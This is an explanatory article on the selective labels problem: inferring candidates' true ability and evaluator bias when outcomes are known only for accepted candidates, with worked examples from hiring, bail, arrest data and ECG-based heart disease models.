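# Inferring candidates' true ability from biased evaluations when outcomes are known only for those accepted

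## The problem: biased scores, and no outcomes for the rejected

Employers, universities, banks, courts and journals choose among candidates in much the same way. Someone scores the candidates, the institution accepts some of them, and it later learns how those people turned out. It rarely learns how the others would have done, so it usually lacks the clearest evidence that the scores were unfair to some candidates, which would be good work by people it rejected. Statisticians, economists and computer scientists have therefore asked how much anyone can infer from such records about all the candidates' true ability and the bias in the scores.

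For example, a firm might receive 1,000 applications, score every applicant and hire 300. A year later, 240 of the 300 have succeeded in the job and 60 have failed. The firm knows only what is in the files of the other 700 applicants. Whether its 80% success rate reflects good hiring depends on how many of those 700 would have succeeded. If none would have, the firm found every capable applicant. If 560 would have (also 80%), hiring 300 applicants at random would have produced the same success rate on average.

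A judge deciding on bail has the same problem as the firm, because only defendants who are released can return to court or fail to. A lender sees repayment only on the loans it grants, a university sees grades only from the students it admits, and a doctor sees test results only for the patients she tests. Lakkaraju and colleagues, in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), gave this situation the name that most researchers now use. In machine learning, a "label" is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict, and here the labels are selective because earlier decisions determine who has one. Their main case was bail, and they devised a method called contraction to test whether an algorithm would predict better than the judges. The problem is older than the name, and Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, connect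 it to econometric work by James Heckman in 1979 and Charles Manski in 1989. *Inference on High Dimensional Selective Labeling Models* (2024) gives "endogenous sample selection" as another term for it.

### Notation

Six symbols cover most of what follows. The decision-maker is whoever accepts or rejects: a person, a panel or an algorithm.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the hiring example |
|---|---|---|
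| Y* | True ability: how well a candidate would do if accepted | 1 for would succeed, 0 for would fail; known for 300 people |
| S | Score: the evaluator's recorded estimate of ability, possibly biased | Known for all 1,000 |
| D | Decision: 1 for accept, 0 for reject | 300 ones and 700 zeros |
| X | Recorded traits | Experience, qualifications |
| G | Group | Sex, ethnicity or any other division across which bias is a concern |
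| U | Unrecorded information: what the decision-maker saw and used but the data do not contain | The impression an applicant made at interview |

Every candidate has a Y*, including those the firm rejected. The recorded outcome Y equals Y* when D = 1 and is blank when D = 0. Some authors fill the blank with a zero. Liu and colleagues, for instance, write Y = ZY*, where Z is 1 if the outcome is observed and 0 otherwise. A rejected candidate and a failed one then both have Y = 0, and only Z distinguishes them. An analyst who ignores Z will count the 700 rejected candidates as failures and report a success rate of 24%.

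U causes more trouble than the rest. The causal diagram in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) has two unobserved quantities, U and Y*. An interviewer may notice that an applicant is evasive about a previous job and reject him for it. If evasive applicants also tend to do badly, U affects both the decision and the outcome, and the rejected differ from the accepted in a way we can't see in any column of the data.

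With these symbols the gap in the firm's knowledge comes down to one number. The success rate the firm would see if it hired everybody is

P(Y* = 1) = P(Y* = 1 | D = 1) × P(D = 1) + P(Y* = 1 | D = 0) × P(D = 0) = 0.8 × 0.3 + λ × 0.7,

where λ is the success rate that the rejected would have had. The firm knows everything on the right except λ. Liu and colleagues point out that, without some restriction on how the selection worked, every λ between 0 and 1 reproduces the observed data exactly, which leaves the overall rate anywhere from 24% to 94%. Nor does λ have to be the same for everyone. It could be 0.9 for the rejected members of one group and 0.1 for those of another, and nothing in the firm's files would contradict it.

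### A harsh evaluator or a weaker pool

The firm does not know how biased its scores are or how able the people it rejected were. It could work out either fairly easily if it knew the other.

Suppose the 1,000 applicants fall into two groups of 500, A and B. The firm hires 200 applicants from A (40%) and 100 from B (20%), and 80% of the hires in each group succeed. Does the evaluator underrate applicants from group B, or were they weaker on average?

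Suppose applicants are either strong and succeed 80% of the time, or weak and succeed 20% of the time. The evaluator gives 70 points to anyone she rates as strong and 50 to anyone she rates as weak, and the firm hires everyone with 70. In group A, 200 of the 500 applicants are strong, and she rates everyone correctly. Here are two accounts of group B.

| Group B | Weaker pool | Harsh evaluator |
|---|---|---|
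| Strong applicants | 100 | 200 |
| Strong applicants whom the evaluator marks down to 50 | 0 | 100 |
| Applicants with a score of 70, all hired | 100 | 100 |
| Hires who succeed | 80 | 80 |
| Rejected applicants who would have succeeded | 80 of 400 | 140 of 400 |
| Success rate if the firm hired the whole group | 32% | 44% |

The firm can see only the third and fourth rows, which are the same in both columns. Under the second account, groups A and B are equally able (44% of group A would also succeed), and half of B's strong applicants lost a job to the evaluator's bias, whereas no strong applicant did under the first. The equal success rates of the hires don't help the firm choose between the accounts, because everyone it hired was strong in both.

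Let k be the number of strong B applicants whom the evaluator marked down. Then k is a bias parameter, a number that says how far the treatment of one group departs from that of another at equal true ability. The 400 rejected members of group B consist of k strong applicants and 400 − k weak ones, so the number who would have succeeded is

0.8k + 0.2(400 − k) = 80 + 0.6k.

The firm could work out that k is 100 if it knew that 140 of the rejected would have succeeded, or work out the 140 if it knew k. It knows neither, and one equation in two unknowns has no single solution, so every k from 0 to 400 fits its files.

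The same difficulty affects most measures of unfairness. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) observes that disparity measures that condition on Y* cannot be determined from selective labels without further assumptions. One such measure is the share of a group's would-be successes whom the firm actually hires. For group B, this is 80 out of 160 (50%) if the pool is weaker and 80 out of 220 (36%) if the evaluator is harsh, and an auditor with full access to the firm's files could not tell which is the case.

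### Why a larger sample does not fill the gap

More data of the same kind would not settle which account of group B is right. Suppose the firm grows tenfold, to 10,000 applicants, 3,000 hires and 2,400 successes. The 95% margin of error around its 80% success rate shrinks from about ±4.5 percentage points to about ±1.4, so the firm knows quite precisely how well its hires do. But it still has no outcomes for the 7,000 applicants it rejected, and both accounts, with every head count multiplied by ten, fit the data as well as they did before.

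Economists have long treated these two difficulties separately. In *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction* (1949), Koopmans divided inference into two steps. The first, estimation, goes from the observations to the probability distribution that produced them, and larger samples help with it. The second, which he called the "identification problem", goes from that distribution to the parameters that describe how people behave. According to *A general theory of identification* (2020), Koopmans coined the word "identifiability" for limits on inference that remain even with infinitely many observations. In *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences*, Manski (1992) describes the study of identification in a way that suits the hiring example, as asking what a researcher could conclude from a sample of unlimited size.

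A quantity is identified if the assumptions and an unlimited amount of the available kind of data would determine its exact value. It is partially identified if they would only confine it to a range. The success rate of the firm's hires is identified, the success rate of all its applicants is partially identified, and λ could take any value. More years of ordinary hiring records would not narrow these ranges, so the firm has to either assume something about how it selected people or get a different kind of data, for instance by hiring some applicants it would normally reject.

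### Missing at random and overlap

The most familiar assumption is that outcomes are missing at random. It holds that accepted and rejected candidates with the same recorded traits have the same distribution of true ability, or in symbols

P(Y* = 1 | X, D = 1) = P(Y* = 1 | X, D = 0).

The name is a little misleading, since the firm does not have to choose at random in the everyday sense and may favour experience as heavily as it likes. The assumption is only that, among applicants with the same experience and the same values of everything else in X, those it hired and those it rejected were equally likely to succeed.

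Suppose experience is the only recorded trait. The firm had 400 experienced applicants and hired 200, of whom 180 succeeded (90%). It had 600 inexperienced applicants and hired 100, of whom 60 succeeded (60%). If outcomes are missing at random, the 200 experienced applicants it rejected would have produced 180 successes and the 500 inexperienced ones 300. Adding these 480 to the 240 successes among the hires gives 720 among all 1,000 applicants, or 72%. The success rate among the hires was higher, at 80%, because a larger share of them were experienced.

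This answer is reliable only if the assumption holds. If the interviewers picked up real signs of ability that nobody wrote down, the rejected were worse than hires with the same experience and 480 is too high. If the interviewers were prejudiced against some capable people, 480 may be too low. The firm cannot check the assumption against outcomes it never saw, so it has to argue from what it knows about how its interviewers made their decisions.

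Missing at random also doesn't help with a kind of candidate whom nobody ever accepts, because it equates rejected candidates with accepted ones who share their traits, and here there are none. A second condition, overlap, therefore requires every kind of candidate to have some chance of acceptance, so that P(D = 1 | X = x) is above zero for every combination of traits x in the pool. Liu and colleagues combine missing at random with strict overlap, which keeps that chance above some fixed positive number. Together, these assumptions give a single answer instead of a range. The stricter version matters in practice because, if the firm hires one in 500 of the applicants without a school certificate, a single employee has to represent the other 499.

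Unlike missing at random, overlap can be checked by looking for combinations of traits with no hires. The two conditions are hard to meet together. Recording more of what the interviewers see makes it more believable that outcomes are missing at random, since less is left over for U. But it also divides the applicants into finer kinds, and more of those kinds will contain no hires. In the extreme case, the firm records everything and follows a fixed rule. Then U is empty, but applicants who fail the rule have no chance of acceptance, and the hires provide no comparison for them. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) similarly argues that the standard corrections for sample selection often fail on selective labels even when there is no unrecorded information. Judging by the title, the reason is that when experts agree in turning down a certain kind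 of case, there are no outcomes for that kind.

### Why experience does not correct the decision-maker

Even a manager who has hired people for twenty years may well not have learned whether her judgment is any good, as the psychologists Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth argued in *Confidence in Judgment* (1978). They started from research in which clinicians' predictions had low validity, and sometimes none, and asked how people could stay confident in such poor judgments. In their subtitle, they called this misplaced confidence the "illusion of validity".

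A firm can hire an applicant who succeeds, hire one who fails, reject one who would have succeeded, or reject one who would have failed. The manager sees only the first two outcomes. She judges herself by the proportion of her hires who succeed, which can be high for reasons that have nothing to do with her.

The success rate among hires depends partly on the base rate, the share of all applicants who would succeed. If 80% of applicants are capable of the job, a manager who picks at random can expect 240 successes in 300 hires. The success rate also depends on the share accepted. If a modestly useful score ranks applicants so that their chance of success climbs steadily from 40% at the bottom to 80% at the top, a firm that hires the top 90% will see 62% of its hires succeed. A firm that hires the top 30% will see 74% succeed, and one that hires only the top 10% will see 78%. The score is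 equally good in each case, but it looks better to the more selective firm. Einhorn and Hogarth built a formal model that combined such features of the task with the validity of the judgment, and found a wide range of conditions in which people could become and remain overconfident in poor judgment.

People also make little effort to look for what they are missing. Einhorn and Hogarth (1981), in *Behavioral Decision Theory*, link this to a general neglect of events that did not occur. To turn a count of successes into a probability, a person must also consider the other cases. They report that experiments meant to train people to seek contrary evidence had mostly failed. Replacing the manager with a statistical model trained on the 300 hires does not solve the problem, because the model has no more outcomes for the 700 than she had. Liu and colleagues warn that accuracy figures computed only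 from observed outcomes may be too optimistic.

Besides being incomplete, outcomes can be influenced by the prediction itself. In Einhorn and Hogarth's example, a waiter in a busy restaurant believes he can tell which customers will tip well, and gives them the best service. If good service brings bigger tips, his predictions will come true even if he can't tell who would have tipped well anyway. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) retells a case from the medical writer Lewis Thomas, in which an early twentieth-century physician in New York was known for diagnosing typhoid before anyone else could, by feeling patients' tongues. His diagnoses always proved right because his hands carried the disease from one patient to the next.

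The counterpart in hiring is a firm that assigns its best mentors to the recruits with the highest scores. Help that every recruit receives doesn't harm the analysis, since Y* means how well a candidate would do if accepted, which includes the help. But giving high scorers better mentors makes them do better than low scorers of the same ability, so even the outcomes the firm has will make its scores look more accurate than they are. Hogarth and colleagues add that, with systematic distortions like these, a larger sample might not help.

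Einhorn and Hogarth describe how the waiter could test his predictions. He would give poor service to some of the customers he expects to tip well, and good service to some of those he expects to tip badly. If his predictions are as good as he thinks, this will cost him money. Einhorn and Hogarth doubted that people who understood this trade-off would necessarily choose to find out whether they were right.

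## Choosing an outcome that can stand for true ability

When the hiring firm counts 240 successes among its 300 hires, it relies on someone's definition of success, which could be a supervisor's rating after a year, a sales figure, or just whether the person still works there. Setting Y equal to Y* for these 300 people assumes that the recorded outcome matches true ability for all of them. If some records are wrong, the firm does not know the true ability of even everyone it hired, and any method that uses their outcomes to estimate the ability of the other 700 will carry the errors over.

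Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, used causal diagrams to separate five ways in which recorded outcomes can mislead.

| Problem | Meaning | In the hiring example |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome measurement error | The record differs systematically from what the decision-maker cares about | Supervisors underrate some good employees |
| Intervention effects | The decision changes the outcome | Training improves the people the firm hires |
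| Selective labels | The outcome exists under only one decision | Nobody rates the 700 rejected applicants |
| Selection bias | Traits of the candidates influenced past decisions | The hires are more experienced than the rest |
| Confounding | Unrecorded information influenced both decision and outcome | Interviewers rejected evasive applicants, who would also have done worse |

If a decision has no effect on the outcome, as when people guess the number of jellybeans in a jar, measurement error is the only one of the five problems that can arise. Hiring, lending and bail decisions affect outcomes, so all five are possible. Researchers often assume these problems are absent. Guerdan and colleagues reviewed 72 experiments on people who make decisions with the help of a model, and 66 of them treated the recorded outcome as correct and unaffected by the decision.

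Measurement error is the natural place to start, because it would remain even if the firm hired everyone who applied.

### A penalty in the outcome

Employers often judge their hiring by supervisors' ratings, but supervisors may share the interviewers' prejudices. *A Meta-Analysis of Ratee Race Effects in Performance Ratings* (Kraiger and Ford, 1985) combined 74 studies of White raters and 14 of Black raters. The average correlation between an employee's race and the rating was 0.183 for White raters and −0.220 for Black raters, so each group tended to rate employees of its own race higher. Real differences in performance could produce a gap in ratings, but they less easily explain why the gap changes direction with the rater's race, although the two groups of raters were mostly judging different people. Harvard Kennedy School describes a more recent study of one firm, in which managers tended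 to rate people of colour, particularly Black employees in the United States, lower than White employees. *The existence and nature of racial bias in supervisory ratings* (Stauffer and Buckley, 2005) re-examined the research behind a common belief among personnel psychologists that these ratings are free of racial bias, and concluded that the belief was mistaken.

The ratings themselves cannot settle the matter. Suppose supervisors rate employees out of 100 and deduct b points from everyone in group B. Then

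Y = Y* − bG,

where G is 1 for group B and 0 for group A. If the hires from A are truly better by Δ points on average, the gap between the two groups' average ratings is

Δ + b.

A gap of 6 points could mean that A is better by 6 and there is no penalty, that the groups are equal and the penalty is 6, or that B is better by 4 and the penalty is 10. Looking at individual ratings doesn't help, because adding any number c to both the penalty and the true ability of everyone in group B leaves every rating the same. With ratings alone, the firm can at most work out how large the penalty would have to be to change its conclusion. Here, it would have to be confident that the penalty is below 6 to say that group A's hires are better.

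If the interviewers deduct points from group B as well, their scores will agree with the ratings and look accurate. Petersen, Holm and colleagues (2023), in *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning*, make the same point about medical models. Random errors in the recorded diagnoses can make a model look worse than it is. Systematic errors lead it to learn the wrong rule, and nobody can detect this if the test data contain the same errors.

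A second measure can separate b from Δ. Suppose the firm also tests its employees' work, on the same scale and with no penalty for group B. The gap in test results is then Δ, and if it is 2 points, b must be 4. But if the test deducts b₂ points from group B, subtracting the test gap from the ratings gap gives only b − b₂. The firm would learn how much harsher the ratings are than the test, but not the size of either penalty.

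It is also risky to guess the direction of the penalty. Models that predict whether a defendant will reoffend usually learn from arrests. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) examined police records of about 3.5 million violent incidents in 16 US states, each with one offender and one victim. Police had arrested 56% of the White offenders and 42% of the Black offenders, so arrests in these incidents understated offending by Black people relative to White people, where one might expect the opposite. The gap was large for robbery (36% against 19%) and small for rape (27% against 25%).

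Much of the gap in arrest rates between Black and White offenders came from differences between places. In Memphis, where 89% of the offenders in simple assaults were Black, police made an arrest in 26% of cases. In and around Nashville, where 57% were Black, police made an arrest in 54% of cases. Within each area, the rates for Black and White offenders were similar. These data leave out crimes that police never heard about, and Fogliato and colleagues cite ample evidence that minorities face a higher risk of arrest for drug and traffic offences. A single correction for "bias in arrests", in either direction, would therefore be wrong for some offences.

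### Adding predictors to a model of a biased outcome

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) proved in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* that when the recorded outcome is biased, adding a predictor to a model can improve predictions of that outcome while making predictions of the true one worse. The common advice to give a model all the available information, since useless predictors can be given no weight, can therefore backfire.

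Their main example is the use of arrests to predict crime. Suppose Ana and Ben each have four past arrests. Police make an arrest for half of all offences in Ana's neighbourhood and for a quarter of those in Ben's, so Ana has probably committed about 8 offences and Ben about 16. If the average is 12, and people tend to move halfway towards it, we would expect 10 future offences from Ana and 14 from Ben, leading to 5 arrests for Ana and 3.5 for Ben. A model that includes the neighbourhood will correctly predict more arrests for Ana, so it will give her the higher risk score even though she is likely to commit fewer crimes. A model without the neighbourhood would give them equal scores.

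The general result is fairly simple. Among people who are alike in the other predictors, let V be the average variance that the extra predictor adds to the model's predictions, and let C be the average covariance between those predictions and the true outcome. The theorem of Zanger-Tishler and colleagues amounts to saying that the extra predictor changes the mean squared error, measured against the true outcome, by

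V − 2C.

When the recorded outcome is correct, or differs from the true outcome only by random noise unrelated to the predictors, C equals V and the error falls by V. When the recorded outcome is biased, C can be less than half of V, or even negative, and then the error rises. An analyst should therefore drop a predictor if, among otherwise similar people, it is correlated with the recorded and true outcomes in opposite directions. She can calculate the correlation with the recorded outcome, but usually has to make an assumption about the correlation with the true outcome.

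Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tried this on 25,918 felony arrests in a large US county between 2013 and 2019. A smaller model predicted rearrest from age and the number of past arrests, and a larger one also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district. Because the researchers couldn't observe who had really reoffended, they simulated it under a range of assumptions about how crime varied between districts. The smaller model predicted simulated crime better if people arrested in heavily policed districts were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age and arrest record, while the larger model did better if they were sufficiently more likely to reoffend. Which model is better therefore depends on the assumption, and the simulations don't show which assumption is true of that county.

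Their medical example is stronger evidence because the data included a more direct measure of what mattered. Some US health systems choose patients for extra care by predicting their future medical costs, and white patients tend to cost more than equally sick Black patients because they have better access to treatment. The researchers trained a model of costs with 150 predictors, including past costs and demographic traits, and another with only the 128 that described current health. They then checked which patients had at least three chronic diseases the following year. However many places the programme had, the smaller model found more of these high-needs patients, and it also enrolled more Black patients. (The data were synthetic, built to resemble confidential patient records.)

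For the hiring firm, a suspicious predictor might be whether an applicant went to the same university as the supervisors. This could predict the supervisors' ratings well but ability hardly at all. The firm can use such a trait to account for who was hired, then leave it out of the model that scores new applicants. It can therefore still record as many traits as possible to make it more believable that outcomes are missing at random, as discussed earlier.

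### When acceptance changes the outcome

Even a perfectly accurate record measures only an applicant's ability if accepted at this firm, because Y* includes the effect of whatever help the firm gives its recruits. The same applicant might have a high Y* at a firm with patient mentors and a low one at a firm without them. If the firm scraps its training programme, its old records will measure a Y* that no longer applies.

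In some settings, ability if accepted is the wrong quantity to estimate. Guerdan and colleagues distinguish "selective opportunity" from "selective intervention". A job, a loan or release on bail is an opportunity, and the decision-maker wants to know how a candidate would do with it. Accepted candidates provide examples of this. A tutoring scheme for struggling students is an intervention, and the school wants to know who would fail without it. It can't learn this from the students it already tutors, since some of them passed only because of the tutoring. If the school trained a model on everyone's results without allowing for this, it would underestimate the risk of failing without tutoring for the students whom tutoring helps most.

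Unequal support is a particular problem for comparisons between groups. Suppose managers give less help to recruits from group B, which lowers their performance by r points. Let Δ₀ be the difference there would be between the groups if everyone had the same support. The gap in ratings is then

Δ₀ + r + b.

An unbiased test of the employees' work would measure Δ₀ + r, without the penalty b. Group B would still score lower, and this would be accurate, because its recruits do perform worse at this firm. The firm would have to change how it treats them to find out how much of the difference it causes.

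Acceptance can also change how accurately an organisation measures the outcome. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2023) re-examines the medical programme that used costs to stand for need. Among patients outside the programme, 37% of those without high needs had high costs, and 39% of those with high needs did not have high costs. Among enrolled patients, the figures were 64% and 13%. A likely reason is that doctors watched enrolled patients more closely and so treated them more at any given level of need. A firm that supervises some recruits closely might likewise record more of their mistakes, even if they make no more than anyone else.

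### Outcomes that depend on a further decision

Sometimes an organisation learns the outcome for a person it has accepted only if someone makes a further decision. Emergency departments admit many patients who might have acute coronary syndrome, a sudden reduction in the blood supply to the heart. They can confirm most cases only by passing a catheter into the heart's arteries, but doctors order this invasive test for only a small minority of patients.

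Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, studied models that predict the syndrome from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. They call a target recoverable if the model's inputs contain the information needed to predict it. Some forms of the syndrome, such as a heart attack from a fully blocked artery, usually leave clear marks on an ECG. Unstable angina, in which the heart muscle gets too little blood but has not yet died, can occur with a normal ECG.

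Selective testing can make a model misleading, rather than merely uninformative, about cases that its inputs can't show. Suppose 1,000 patients have normal ECGs and 1,000 have abnormal ones, and 100 in each group have disease that the ECG does not show. Another 300 of those with abnormal ECGs have disease that it does show. Doctors test 90% of the patients with abnormal ECGs. When the ECG is normal, they rely on symptoms and blood tests, so they test 80 of the 100 patients with disease and only 45 of the 900 without it.

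| | Normal ECG | Abnormal ECG |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with disease | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 400 of 1,000 (40%) |
| Tested patients with disease | 80 of 125 (64%) | 360 of 900 (40%) |
| Untested patients with disease | 20 of 875 (2%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |

A model trained on the tested patients would associate a normal ECG with higher risk than an abnormal one, so it would rank the untested patients in the wrong order.

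To look for this in practice, Schubert and colleagues took three existing ECG models and trained them further on 2,437 emergency visits at an urban academic hospital that led to catheterisation. The target was whether doctors inserted a stent or performed a bypass within ten days. The models ranked these patients well, with an AUC between 0.740 and 0.770. (The AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance.) The researchers then applied the models to 65,854 visits with no cardiac testing, using major cardiac events within 30 days as the outcome. The AUC for these visits was between 0.381 and 0.478, worse than chance.

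They also trained separate models for different forms of the disease on ECGs from 13,589 patients in Chongqing, all of whom had had the invasive test, and applied these models to the same untested visits.

| Training target | AUC for cardiac events among the untested |
|---|---|
| Heart attack from a blocked artery | 0.709 |
| Unstable angina | 0.310 |
| Any acute coronary syndrome | 0.517 |

The tenth of visits with the lowest scores for unstable angina had a cardiac event rate of 34.3%, compared with 5.7% for the tenth with the highest scores.

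Selective testing may not account for all of this. The outcome for untested patients was a cardiac event, which can happen without a missed diagnosis and is different from the outcome used to train the hospital's own models. Even among tested patients, the unstable angina model was worse than chance at predicting cardiac events (AUC 0.402). In Chongqing, the patients without unstable angina included people with heart attacks, so that model may partly have learned to recognise ECGs that don't look like a heart attack.

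The researchers' simulations isolate the mechanism better. The ranking reversed only when testing was selective and part of the disease was unrecoverable. Under those conditions, it reversed even for a model that perfectly estimated risk among the tested patients. Reweighting the tested patients to resemble the untested ones in their ECGs left the AUC at 0.378. Weights that also used the doctors' other information raised it to 0.638, as did training only on the recoverable part of the disease.

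The hiring decision can cause the same reversal. If the firm hires people with weak CVs only when they are brilliant at interview, those hires may do better than the rest, and a model trained on CVs alone would then learn to rate weak CVs higher. A narrower outcome that CVs help predict, such as passing a technical exam, might be a safer target, although it would leave out the abilities that only the interview reveals.

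### Checking an outcome

Guerdan and colleagues recommend a thought experiment called the Oracle Test, which they credit to Alexandra Chouldechova and co-workers. You imagine a model that predicts the recorded outcome perfectly and ask what would still worry you about using it. If you would still worry that supervisors dislike some of their staff, a better model won't help, and the firm needs a better outcome to predict.

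The most useful check is a second outcome whose errors have a different source. Customer complaints or an audit of finished work might qualify, but another rating by the same supervisor does not. The firm can train a model on one outcome and test whether the model also predicts the other, as in the comparison of medical costs with chronic disease.

A second measure can be valuable even if the firm can't afford it for everyone. For yes-or-no outcomes, *How to be fair?* (2024) shows that if bias flips some of the records, the recorded success rate is a linear function of the true one. Let p be the true success rate among hires of a given kind, α the share of failures whom supervisors pass, and β the share of successes whom they fail. The recorded rate is

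(1 − β)p + α(1 − p).

Guerdan and colleagues show that two suitable outside facts are enough to find α and β. Suppose supervisors pass half of the employees whom the firm knows to be failing, so α is 0.5, and the true success rate of the 300 hires, as measured by an audit, is 75% rather than the recorded 80%. Then 0.8 = (1 − β) × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.25, so β is 0.1, and a group with a true success rate of p has a recorded rate of 0.5 + 0.4p. The recorded rates of 90% for experienced hires and 60% for inexperienced hires therefore imply true rates of 100% and 25%.

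This calculation assumes that the error rates are the same for every kind of hire. If supervisors are biased against group B, the firm needs separate, accurate error rates for each group. In simulations with 60,000 cases, the researchers' method predicted the true outcome with 73–75% accuracy when given the correct error rates and 65–69% when it had to estimate them.

Another check is blind rating, in which the rater doesn't know the employee's hiring score or, where possible, their group. The firm could have the same work marked with and without names. If group B is 6 points behind with names and 2 points behind without, knowing who did the work accounts for 4 points of the gap. The rater should not see employees' self-ratings either. In the study that Harvard Kennedy School describes, women gave themselves lower ratings than men gave themselves, and a manager who starts from those numbers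 may reproduce the difference in their own ratings. Blind marking fails if the work reveals the author's group, and it can't undo the effects of unequal support.

Finally, the firm can check whether two outcomes correlate equally strongly within each group. *The Relation of Job Knowledge, Job Performance, and Supervisory Ratings* found across 25 studies that ratings correlated more strongly with measures of work performance for Black employees than for White ones. That suggests the ratings did not mean quite the same thing for both groups. Equal correlations would not have shown that the ratings were unbiased, however, because deducting the same number of points from everyone in a group leaves the correlation within that group unchanged.

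To detect a constant penalty, the firm has to compare the ratings of employees from different groups who have the same result on the second measure. Noise in that measure can make fair ratings look biased. If half of the variation in test results within each group is noise, and group A is truly better by 4 points, then employees with equal test results will have ratings that differ by 2 points on average, even if the supervisors are fair. Testing each employee several times and averaging the results would reduce this error.

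## Estimating bias from scores and hiring records alone

The checks above need outcomes for at least some of the people the firm hired. A firm may have none, perhaps because its recruits are too new or because nobody recorded how they did. It still has its scores and a list of whom it hired.

In the earlier example, the firm hired 200 of 500 applicants from group A and 100 of 500 from group B, and its records were consistent with either a weaker group B or an evaluator who was harsh on group B. If the firm assumes that the two groups are equally able, it can rule out the first explanation. Group B must then contain 200 strong applicants, as group A does, so the evaluator marked down 100 of them. This estimate requires no outcomes from group B, but it depends entirely on the assumption of equal ability.

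### A model of biased hiring

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *Selection Problems in the Presence of Implicit Bias*, used the assumption of equal ability to derive a formula for estimating bias. They mainly studied the Rooney Rule, which the National Football League adopted in 2002 to require teams to interview at least one minority candidate for a head coaching job. Whether such a rule improves the choice of candidates depends on how biased the employer is, so they also asked how to estimate bias from past hiring.

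In their model, true ability follows the same power law in both groups:

P(Y* ≥ t) = t^−(1+δ), for t ≥ 1.

A few candidates are then far better than the rest. If δ is 1, one candidate in 100 has an ability of at least 10, and one in 10,000 has an ability of at least 100. A smaller δ makes exceptional candidates more common. Kleinberg and Raghavan chose this distribution because it roughly describes researchers' lifetime citations and authors' and performers' sales.

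The employer scores each member of group A at their true ability and each member of group B at their true ability divided by a bias parameter β. A β of 1 means no bias, and a β of 2 halves the scores of group B. The pool contains α applicants from B for every applicant from A, and each year the employer hires the person with the highest score.

To get a score above s, an applicant from B needs an ability above βs. The probability of this is

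(βs)^−(1+δ) = s^−(1+δ) / β^(1+δ),

which is the probability for an applicant from A divided by β^(1+δ). With n applicants from A and αn from B, group B therefore produces about as many high scores as αn/β^(1+δ) extra applicants from A would. In a large pool, the probability that the top score belongs to someone from B is

p = (α/β^(1+δ)) / (1 + α/β^(1+δ)) = 1 / (1 + β^(1+δ)/α).

Kleinberg and Raghavan found that approximations of this kind are already good with about 50 applicants.

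Now suppose the firm has made one hire a year for m years, and N of the hires came from B. The maximum-likelihood estimate is the value of β that makes this record most probable. Let κ stand for β^(1+δ), and let αᵢ be the ratio of B to A applicants in year i. The probability of hiring from B that year is αᵢ/(αᵢ + κ), and the probability of hiring from A is κ/(αᵢ + κ). Multiplying the probabilities for all m years and taking the logarithm gives, apart from a constant,

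(m − N) log κ − Σ log(αᵢ + κ).

This is greatest where its slope is zero, which happens when

Σ 1 / (1 + β^(1+δ)/αᵢ) = N.

The left side is the number of hires from B that the model predicts, so the best estimate of β is the one for which the prediction matches the record. The prediction falls steadily as β rises, so at most one value fits. (If the firm never hired anyone from B, no finite value does.) When α is the same every year, the solution is

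β^(1+δ) = α(m/N − 1).

For example, a firm might have made 30 hires from pools with one applicant from B for every two from A. Without bias, we would expect 10 of the hires to be from B, but only 4 were. Then β^(1+δ) is 0.5 × (30/4 − 1) = 3.25, so β is about 1.8 if δ is 1, and about 2.2 if δ is 0.5.

If the groups were equally able and the firm unbiased, 4 or fewer of its 30 hires would come from B about 1.2% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the shortfall. But with so few hires, the size of the bias is very uncertain. A 95% confidence interval for B's long-run share of hires runs from about 4% to 31%, which corresponds to a β between 1.1 and 3.6 if δ is 1. According to Kleinberg and Raghavan's formula, requiring this firm to include someone from B among two finalists would raise the finalists' expected ability only if β were above about 2.9, and the firm's record is too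 short to show whether it is.

### What hiring records and scores leave open

A longer record would narrow the range for β^(1+δ), but would not separate β from δ, because the chance of hiring from group B depends only on this combination. A firm that kept every applicant's score could estimate β without knowing δ. In the model, dividing the ability of everyone in group B by β also divides the group's median by β, so if the median score is 1.41 in group A and 0.78 in group B, β must be about 1.8.

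Even complete scores cannot separate bias from a real difference in ability. Suppose the abilities of applicants from B really are lower by a factor γ. Their scores are then lower by a factor βγ, and both the scores and the hiring record depend on β and γ only through this product. The following four explanations fit the example equally well if δ is 1.

| β | γ | Meaning | True ability of a B applicant with a score of 6 |
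|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 1 | Equal groups, biased scores | 10.8 |
| 1.5 | 1.2 | Some bias, and B is somewhat weaker | 9 |
| 1 | 1.8 | Fair scores, and B is much weaker | 6 |
| 3.6 | 0.5 | Very biased scores, and B is twice as able | 21.6 |

If this applicant is competing with an applicant from A who scored 9, the firm should prefer the B applicant under the first and last accounts and the A applicant under the third, and be indifferent under the second.

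The groups could also differ in how common exceptional ability is. Suppose the exponent 1+δ is 2 for group A and 2.2 for group B, and the firm scores everyone correctly. Average ability is then 2 in group A and 1.83 in group B, a difference of about 8%. We expect one of every 100 applicants from A to score above 10, but only 0.63 of every 100 from B. An analyst who assumed δ = 1 for both groups would estimate β at about 1.26. With pools of 10,000, where the best applicants score around 100, the estimate would be about 1.58, and it would keep rising with larger pools even though the firm is unbiased.

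### Using the whole distribution of scores

A list of hires also reveals little about how bias affects scores below the cutoff. Suppose scores in group A follow a normal distribution with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, and the firm hires everyone above 80. It will hire 2.3% of group A. It might hire 0.6% of group B because B's scores have the same standard deviation but average 55, or because they average 60 but have a standard deviation of only 8. The firm can tell these apart by looking at all the scores.

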